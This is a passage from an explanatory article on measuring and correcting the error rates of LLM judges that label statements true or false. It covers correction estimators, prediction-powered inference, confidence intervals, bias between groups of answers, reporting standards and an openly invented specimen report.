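The correction needs both error rates, and a test on falsehoods supplies only one. Suppose testers know that GPT-5.2 catches 96.2% of false statements but have never tested it on true ones. A raw score of 13.8% could then mean almost anything:

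| If the judge's accuracy on true items is | The real share of true statements is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 16.3% | 80% |
| 13.8% | 100% |

Neither having the judge read more of the model's statements nor testing it on more falsehoods would narrow this range.

Testers could still compare two models. GPT-5.2 would label 3.8% of statements true even if all of them were false. Subtracting this from the two raw scores leaves 10 points for one model and 5 for the other. The first model therefore makes true statements twice as often as the second, whatever the judge's accuracy on true statements. But the testers couldn't tell whether the two rates were 80% and 40% or 10% and 5%.

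### How uncertain the corrected share is

Testers have to estimate *t* and *a* from a calibration set, a collection of items that both people and the judge have labelled. The corrected share is then uncertain for three reasons: the judge has read only a sample of the model's statements, and each of its two accuracies is itself an estimate. Lee and colleagues combine all three. If the judge has read *n* statements, and the calibration set has *T* true items and *F* false ones, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

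1.96 × √[ *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *g*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*T* + (1 − *g*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*F* ] / (*t* + *a* − 1)

Suppose the judge from their example reads 1,000 statements and labels 54% of them true, and the calibration set has 100 items of each kind. The corrected share is 40%, with a margin of about ±11 points. Lee and colleagues' full formula adjusts slightly for limited samples and gives an interval from 28% to 51%. An ordinary interval around the raw score is much narrower, from 51% to 57%, but misses the real value of 40%.

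Most of this uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Even if the judge read a million statements, the margin would still be nearly ±10 points.

Lee and colleagues tested the intervals on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. They estimated how often each of six models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the real win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but their average width was 18 to 27 percentage points. Splitting the data at random also favoured the method, because it ensured that the calibration items resembled the rest.

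### Dividing the calibration set

An even split between true and false items is rarely the most efficient. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten items of each kind to get rough values for *t* and *a*, and then using this rule for the whole set:

*F* / *T* = (1/*s* − 1) × √[(1 − *a*) / (1 − *t*)]

The rule assigns more items to the kind, true or false, that the judge gets wrong more often. It also assigns more true items when the judge accepts most statements. For the judge in the example, it would divide 200 items into 119 false and 81 true, which would lower the margin only slightly, from ±11.1 to ±10.6 points.

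However, the rule assumes that both accuracies are close to 100%, and it fails badly for a judge with a strong rejection bias. For GPT-5.2 and a model that is right 80% of the time, the rule would assign 114 of 200 items to false statements, but the margin formula gives the smallest margin with 23 false items and 177 true ones. Even if the judge read unlimited statements, the margin would be about ±50 points with the rule, ±47 with an even split and ±37 with the best split. Testers with a judge like this could try different splits in the margin formula, but finding another judge would be better, because ±37 points is too wide for almost any purpose.

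### When human labels alone are better

People who label 200 calibration items could instead label 200 randomly chosen statements from the model itself and report the share that are true. If the real share is 40%, the margin of error would be about ±7 points, narrower than the ±11 from the corrected judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on true and false statements and can rate an unlimited number of them, its accuracy must be above about 85%. Even a judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if between 17% and 83% of the statements are true. Lee and colleagues report on their conference poster that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. Those judges were predicting people's preferences, so judges of factual truth might do better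 or worse.

The correction can still save work when testers reuse a calibration set. Once they know a judge's error rates, they can correct its results for many models, or for new statements every week, without further labelling. The saving depends on the error rates staying the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It doesn't estimate the judge's two error rates. Instead, people label a random sample of the same statements that the judge is assessing, and testers measure how far the judge's total is off:

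corrected share = share the judge labels true in the full set + (share people label true in the sample − share the judge labels true in the sample)

If the judge labels 54% of the sample true and people label 40% of it true, the judge's share is 14 percentage points higher. If the judge also labels 54% of all statements true, the corrected share is 54 − 14, or 40%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. It starts with the share of the sample that people label true, then adds λ times the judge's rate on the full set minus its rate on the sample. When λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and when λ is 1, the result is the same as plain PPI. Testers choose the λ that gives the smallest margin of error.

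In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples if the calibration set is a random sample of the material. The margins below come from their formulas and assume a model whose statements are true 40% of the time, with 1,000 statements labeled by the judge alone and another 200 labeled by both people and the judge.

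| Method | Judge with 90% accuracy on true items and 70% on false | Judge with 95% accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.6 | ±4.8 |
| PPI | ±6.9 | ±4.3 |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 | ±3.9 |

All three corrections improve on human labels alone with the better judge, but only PPI++ does with the weaker one.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. In a random sample of 200 statements, the share that people label true is already a decent estimate of the share of true statements overall, and PPI uses that estimate too. Chen and colleagues also show that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be in large samples without further assumptions.

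*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) argues that PPI and similar methods may be imprecise when human labels are scarce, because they don't model how the judge errs. Chen and colleagues' proof applies to large samples, so it doesn't rule this out.

### When the calibration set has a different mix

Lee and colleagues accept that their method can be less precise, but they argue that PPI gives biased results if the share of true statements differs between the calibration set and the material being measured. Such differences are common because testers often build calibration sets deliberately or reuse old ones.

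Suppose 75% of the calibration items are true, but only 50% of the new model's statements are. The judge in the example labels 75% of the calibration items true, the same share as people do, so PPI makes no correction. The judge labels 60% of the new statements true, so PPI's estimate is 60%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct 50% because it uses only the judge's accuracy on each kind of item. PPI++ is even less accurate than PPI here because it relies more on the human labels, which come from a set with a higher share of true items. With λ at 0.5, its estimate would be 67.5%.

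The two sides agree on the mathematics but make different assumptions about the calibration set. PPI needs the set to be a random sample of the material being measured, but it works even if the judge makes quite different errors on that material than elsewhere. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows any mix of true and false items in the set, but the judge's accuracy on each kind must be the same there as in the material. If the falsehoods in the material are harder to spot than those in the calibration set, the corrected rate will still be wrong.

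Testers should therefore use PPI++ if they can have people label a random sample of each model's statements. If they instead have a purpose-built test set, such as one with equal numbers of true and false items, they need the Rogan–Gladen estimator and should check that the items resemble the statements being judged.

### Correcting very low rates

When false items are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, and they also distort a measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. A language model labels a new random sample of posts every day. The problem is the same as measuring the share of false statements, with rule-breaking posts as the false items.

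In one of their examples, 0.1% of views go to rule-breaking posts, and the judge catches 90% of those views and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million views, the judge would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 999. The measured rate would be 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of the time.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can correct this, but only with a very precise estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. If people check 1,000 acceptable posts, the judge will wrongly flag one on average, but it could easily flag none or two. The corrected rate would be 0.21% if it flagged none, more than double the real rate, and slightly below zero if it flagged two. Dobi and colleagues therefore spend most of their checking budget on acceptable posts.

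Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and monitors the judge's errors. It applies the correction only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's disagreement with people becomes nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect. This avoids adding noise to the daily figures when the judge's errors are small, though the published rate may then be off by around a tenth.

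The choice of calibration items also affects the corrected rate. Pinterest counts views, so an error on a popular post affects the result more than an error on one few people see. If the judge errs more often on popular posts, a calibration set that counts every post once will understate its error rates. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the posts for human checking from the same weighted random sample they use for the daily measurement.

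### Error rates that differ between models or groups

A correction based on average error rates can make a comparison worse. Suppose models A and B are both right 80% of the time, but B words its statements more cautiously and the judge is more likely to reject statements worded that way. The judge accepts 90% of A's true statements and catches 70% of its false ones. For B, the figures are 70% and 90%. If the calibration set has equal numbers of statements from each model, the average acceptance rate for true statements and the average catch rate for false ones are both 80%.

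| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share of true statements | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Share the judge labels true | 78% | 58% | 20 points |
| Share after correction with average error rates | 97% | 63% | 33 points |

The judge scores two equally truthful models 20 points apart, and the correction widens the gap to 33 points. The corrected rates still average 80%, so the method works for the two models combined but misleads anyone who compares them. This could happen with any judge that favours answers from its own model family.

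Yue and Vance (2026) found this problem in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from news sites as toxic or not, and compared its labels with the majority votes of human raters. Haiku tended to mistake addressing someone directly for toxicity. Among comments that the raters considered acceptable, it labeled as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with at least four.

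Replies deep in a conversation use "you" more often, so Haiku's false-alarm rate was higher there. The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies in the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Correcting for Haiku's average error rates more than doubled this false trend, to 2.02 points per level.

Haiku's errors on comments that say "you" probably come from the wording, though the raters might have missed real rudeness in them. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" and similar words in a sample of the comments, about two-thirds of Haiku's error in the trend disappeared. Haiku was also much more likely to flag comments that used "you" several times, even when no rater had found anything wrong with them.

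They then tested the correction on many combinations of labelling model, dataset and pattern, using 2,000 human-checked comments for each. In 56% of the 441 combinations where they could calculate a correction, it moved the result further from the human-labelled one. The corrected 95% intervals usually missed the human-labelled result, and almost never contained it in at least half of all combinations.

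These results concern trends and other relationships within conversations, such as whether toxic comments attract toxic replies, so they don't mean that correction would make 56% of simple rates worse. If Yue and Vance had wanted only the overall share of toxic comments, the average error rates from a random sample would have been the right ones to use. But anyone who compares models, topics or periods faces a similar problem to theirs, because a judge's errors may differ between the groups.

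As a remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping answers by a feature that affects the judge, such as length, then estimating the error rates and correcting the result separately for each group before averaging. Testers need enough human labels in every group and must know which feature matters. Overall agreement between the judge and people doesn't show which feature that is. Yue and Vance show that even a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 could produce a clearly rising or a clearly falling trend on their data.

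Their own method, Threadsafe, doesn't require the testers to know the cause. It uses the judge's scores to predict the human labels, then has people label a random selection of comments, in which those that affect the result most are more likely to be chosen. These labels are used to correct the predictions, much as in PPI. About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 were not enough to distinguish the slight real fall from no change.

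PPI++ uses the same kind of correction but selects comments with equal probability, which was less reliable when a few comments strongly affected the result. With 250 labels, its 95% intervals contained the right value 89% of the time on average and 55% in the worst case.

### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes testers only need to know whether a model's rate of false answers is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. The test assumes that the model is at or over the limit, and certifies it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. The aim is for a model at or over the limit to be certified no more than 5% of the time.

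The test converts the limit into the share of answers that the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit. With a limit *L*, accuracy on false items *a* and false-alarm rate *f*, that share is:

*L* × *a* + (1 − *L*) × *f*

It then subtracts a safety margin for the same three sources of uncertainty as in Lee and colleagues' formula. The model passes if the share the judge flags is below the resulting threshold.

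Suppose the limit is 10% false answers, and the judge catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The judge would flag 13.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. If the judge reads 10,000 answers, and people check another 400 and find that 20 are false, the safety margin is about 2.1 points. The model therefore passes if the judge flags less than 11.4% of its answers. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would pass about 96% of tests.

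But a test using only the 400 human labels would pass the same model about 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues give an exact condition for when the judge helps, and this judge doesn't meet it. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2%. The better the model, the fewer false answers the human-checked sample contains, and the more accurate the judge has to be.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, Feng and colleagues' test beat human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually did better still, certifying more of the models that were under the limit. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their method shows testers the judge's two error rates, which helps them choose or improve a judge. They also found that every method did worse than an ideal test that knew those error rates exactly. Testers can close part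 of that gap if they already have reliable limits on the error rates, for example from earlier checks.

The 5% guarantee is less firm than the paper's abstract suggests. Feng and colleagues claim there that their method controls this error in finite samples, but their proof allows an additional error that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small. They also warn against using the same human labels to choose a judge and certify a model. If testers try several judges and keep the one that looks best on those labels, its estimated error rates will probably be too low, and the test may pass models that should fail.

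## Setting the sample size and writing the report

A judge's measured accuracies on true and false statements can both be far off if testers use only a few of each. Each accuracy depends only on its own kind of statement, so testers have to choose a sample size for each kind and report a separate uncertainty interval for each accuracy.

### The Wilson interval

Suppose a judge labels a share *r* of *n* items correctly. With *z* = 1.96, the ends of the 95% Wilson interval are:

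( *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ] ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval contains every real accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed one. In the headline test by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly labeled 18 of 20 false headlines, or 90%, which gives an interval from about 70% to 97%. If its real accuracy were 70%, chance could raise the result on 20 headlines by about 20 points, just enough to reach 90%. If its real accuracy were 97%, chance could lower the result by about seven points, just enough to bring it down to 90%. ChatGPT correctly labeled 3 of the 20 true headlines, which gives an interval from about 5% to 36%.

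These intervals are far apart, so 20 headlines of each kind were enough to show that ChatGPT did much better on false ones, but too few to show whether it catches three-quarters of false headlines or nearly all of them.

The more familiar formula, *r* ± 1.96 × √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*], gives 77% to 103% for 18 of 20 and a zero-width interval for 20 of 20. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the test results, also fails on a perfect score, because every sample drawn from 20 correct answers is 100% correct. Drawing on simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no scores on 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100.

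The table shows what different numbers of items of one kind can establish.

| Items of one kind | Interval if the judge gets 90% right | Interval if it gets 50% right | Highest plausible error rate if it makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 30% to 70% | 15% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 37% to 63% | 6% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 40% to 60% | 3% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 43% to 57% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 45% to 55% | 0.75% |
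| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 47% to 53% | 0.3% |

For most purposes, 100 to 200 true items and as many false ones are a reasonable start. Comparing two judges can take more. If one judge's real accuracy on false items is 90% and the other's is 80%, a test needs about 200 false items per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the accuracies are 90% and 85%, it needs nearly 700. Giving both judges the same items usually lowers the number needed, because some items are hard for both.

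### The rule of three

The last column of the table comes from the rule of three. If a judge makes no errors on *n* items, its error rate is probably below 3/*n*. For example, a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of true items has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of accepting 300 in a row. So if a judge accepts all 300 true items in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

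One false alarm in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Testers who need to show that a rate is below 2% shouldn't plan on seeing no false alarms. A judge whose real rate is 1% will make about eight false alarms on 800 true items, and the Wilson interval for 8 of 800 ends just below 2%.

### Equal and unequal halves

If 2% of a site's posts are false, a random sample of 400 will contain only about eight false ones. A judge that catches seven of the eight could have a true accuracy on false posts anywhere from 53% to 98%. A set with 200 true and 200 false posts lets testers measure accuracy on each kind well, but false posts are far more common in it than on the site. The judge's overall accuracy and precision on that set are therefore poor guides to everyday use until testers recalculate them for a base rate of 2%.

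Collot and colleagues also consider a balanced set ideal, but point out that testers seldom get one. They don't know the labels while they are collecting items, and examples of rare faults are hard to find. Discarding surplus true items to make the halves equal wastes finished labeling work and doesn't make the accuracy estimate for either half more precise.

Unequal numbers of true and false posts are better when one error rate matters more. Suppose a judge catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If 2% of all posts are false, about 48% of its flags will be correct. If the testers measured the false-alarm rate on 200 true posts, the confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the share of correct flags could be between 27% and 70%. With 1,000 true posts, the range narrows to between 37% and 59%. Adding more false posts would hardly help, because uncertainty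 about the catch rate changes the share of correct flags by only a percentage point or two.

Testers should also include more items of whichever type, true or false, the judge gets wrong more often. If they expect about 50% accuracy on true items and 95% on false ones, using a little over twice as many true items as false ones gives the most precise estimate of balanced accuracy. The best split can differ when the goal is to correct a measured rate.

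### What the intervals leave out

The Wilson interval accounts only for chance in which items were selected for the test, and it assumes that the items are independent. If testers make five false versions of each of 40 claims, they have 200 false items but may learn little more than they would from 40. Running the same items again doesn't increase the sample size, though it shows how often the judge changes its answer.

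Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard intervals also ignore the choice of prompt, temperature and judge model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 86 of 100 honest hotel reviews with a neutral prompt, an interval of 78% to 91%. With a warning about deception added to the prompt, it accepted 39. Messing finds that more data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the result for one setup. Testers can try several reasonable prompts and report the range of results alongside the interval.

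### What a report must contain

A report on a judge of truth should contain:

- The counts in all four cells. Readers can use them to calculate any other score, whichever label the testers called "positive".
- Both accuracies, each with its interval.
- The source of the true items and of the false items. If the sources differ in style, topic or date, the judge may have recognised the source.
- How people checked the labels, and whether they had seen the judge's answers, which could have swayed them.
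- Results by group and by kind of falsehood, because an average can hide a group that the judge treats badly.
- The exact prompt, model version, settings and search access. A change in any of these can reverse a judge's bias.
- The number of "unsure" answers, refusals and unreadable answers on true and on false items, and how the testers scored them.
- The share of flags that would be right at the expected base rate, and where that base rate comes from.

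Counts are especially useful because readers can calculate intervals from them. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 249 of 1,421 true entertainment stories and 28 of 379 true hard-news stories, which gives intervals of 16% to 20% and 5% to 10% for the two false-alarm rates.

When testers use a judge to compare models, they should also report its accuracies separately for each model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions. Its Youden's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Readers could not have seen this problem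 from accuracies pooled across the two models.

### Existing standards

Medicine has had a standard for this kind of report since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. For an AI judge, the test is the judge and the best available diagnosis is the human label.

| Content of the report | What STARD 2015 requires |
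|---|---|
| Counts in all four cells | Required (item 23) |
| Both accuracies with intervals | Intervals required, but researchers choose the measures (item 24) |
| Source of each half | Required (items 6 to 9) |
| How people checked the labels | Required, including whether they knew the test's results (items 10b, 11 and 13b) |
| Results by group and by kind of falsehood | Any such analyses, marked as planned or exploratory (item 17) |
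| Exact prompt and model version | Enough detail to repeat the test (item 10a) |
| Treatment of "unsure" answers | Required (item 15) |
| Precision at the expected base rate | Not required, though researchers must state the intended use (item 3) |

STARD also includes items that the list above leaves out, such as how researchers chose the sample size and whether they set the threshold in advance. Two of its items cover how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other conditions the rest had. For a judge of truth, the equivalents would be how subtle the false items are and how implausible the true ones sound.

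Guidance for AI judges is newer and less complete. Fiedler's seven-point checklist is the closest to complete on the statistics. It covers accuracy on true statements, accuracy on false statements and Youden's J, all with intervals, and a statement of which sources of random variation the intervals include. It omits the prompt, the treatment of "unsure" answers and the precision in use.

Official guidance covers the prompt but not the two error rates. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide tells evaluators to record the model version and prompt templates, report uncertainty, and check judges against human labels on a representative sample. An evaluator could do all this and report only overall agreement.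 If most answers in the sample were true, that figure would show little about how often the judge accepts false ones. The guide builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comment on that draft until March 2026.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) fills some of the gaps. It asks researchers to report how they validated the correct labels, including ambiguous ones, and how they classified refusals and malformed answers. It also asks for the judge's prompt and configuration, and for independent checks of the judge's bias.

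A reporting standard doesn't guarantee complete reports. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of about 20 of the standard's 30 items.

### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented judge, Heron, that checks claims in a newspaper's draft articles.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
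| Use | Heron flags claims, and a fact-checker reads every flagged claim. |
| Judge | Model "Kestrel 2", version of 14 August 2026, at temperature 0. Web search was on, with the newspaper's own site blocked. The test ran on 2 November 2026. |
| Prompt | "Today is [date]. Is this claim true? Answer TRUE, FALSE or UNSURE. Claim: [claim]" |
| True items | 300 claims drawn at random from 2026 drafts. As in the drafts overall, two in five concern events after the model's training cutoff. |
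| False items | 100 errors that fact-checkers had found in 2026 drafts, and 100 other true claims in which an editor changed one fact. |
| Labels | Two fact-checkers labelled 520 candidates separately, without seeing Heron's answers. They disagreed on 34. A third settled 14 of these, and the newspaper dropped the other 20 as ambiguous. |
| "Unsure" answers | These count as "false", because a fact-checker reads those claims too. |
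| Sample size | The newspaper expected a false-alarm rate near 8% and wanted a margin of about three points. |
| Groups | The newspaper chose all the groups before the test. |

Heron gave these answers:

| | "True" | "False" | "Unsure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True items** | 276 | 15 | 9 | 300 |
| **False items** | 22 | 170 | 8 | 200 |

With "unsure" counted as "false", the results are:

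| Measure | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true items | 276 of 300 | 92% | 88% to 95% |
| True, before the training cutoff | 172 of 180 | 96% | 91% to 98% |
| True, after the training cutoff | 104 of 120 | 87% | 79% to 92% |
| All false items | 178 of 200 | 89% | 84% to 93% |
| False, errors found in drafts | 83 of 100 | 83% | 74% to 89% |
| False, changed by an editor | 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |

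Balanced accuracy is 90.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. On a second run, Heron changed 11 of its 500 answers, and neither overall accuracy changed by more than a point.

An earlier audit found that about 3% of claims in drafts were false. At that rate, 10,000 claims would include about 300 false ones. Heron would catch about 249 of these, based on its accuracy on real errors, and would wrongly flag about 776 true claims. About 24% of its flags would be correct, though uncertainty in its false-alarm rate puts the range at 18% to 32%. These results support using Heron to decide which claims a fact-checker reads first, but not deleting claims automatically or trusting claims just because Heron didn't flag them.

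### Reading a claim of 96%

Suppose a developer advertises that "our judge detects 96% of false statements". Readers should first ask for the counts, because the margin of error depends on them. If the judge caught 24 of 25 false statements, its real detection rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If it caught 960 of 1,000, the range is 95% to 97%. The counts would also show whether 96% is the share of false statements the judge caught or the share of its flags that were right, since people sometimes use "detects" loosely for the second.

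The next question is how many true statements the judge rejected. If the developer doesn't report this, the judge's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 98%, and readers can't tell how far to trust a flag. If 5% of statements are false, 72% of the judge's flags will be right if it rejects 2% of true statements, but only 11% if it rejects 40%.

Readers should also ask where the false statements came from and who judged them false. Heron's developer could truthfully have advertised 95% by leaving out the real errors. Without an answer, readers can't tell what kind of falsehood the 96% applies to, and real errors may be harder to catch. If another AI model supplied the labels, the figure may partly measure how often the two models agree.

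How a developer counts "unsure" answers can greatly change the reported accuracy. If a judge answers "unsure" on 50 of 100 false statements and gets 48 of the other 50 right, the developer could leave out the "unsure" answers and report 96%, although the judge caught only 48% of the false statements. Readers can't tell whether this happened unless the developer explains how it counted "unsure" answers.

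Readers should ask which model version and prompt produced the result, and whether the developer chose them using the test items. Tuning a setup on the data used for the final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A judge tuned this way will probably do worse on new statements. The reported result may also no longer apply if the version or prompt has changed since the test.

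If 96% means the share of all false statements caught, but all these questions go unanswered, the claim shows only that the judge once rejected nearly all of some set of statements that somebody considered false. The judge therefore didn't accept almost everything in that test, but this isn't a reason to trust its flags. A reader with access to the judge can learn more by giving it 30 varied statements that are certainly true. If it accepts them all, its false-alarm rate on statements like those is probably below 10%.
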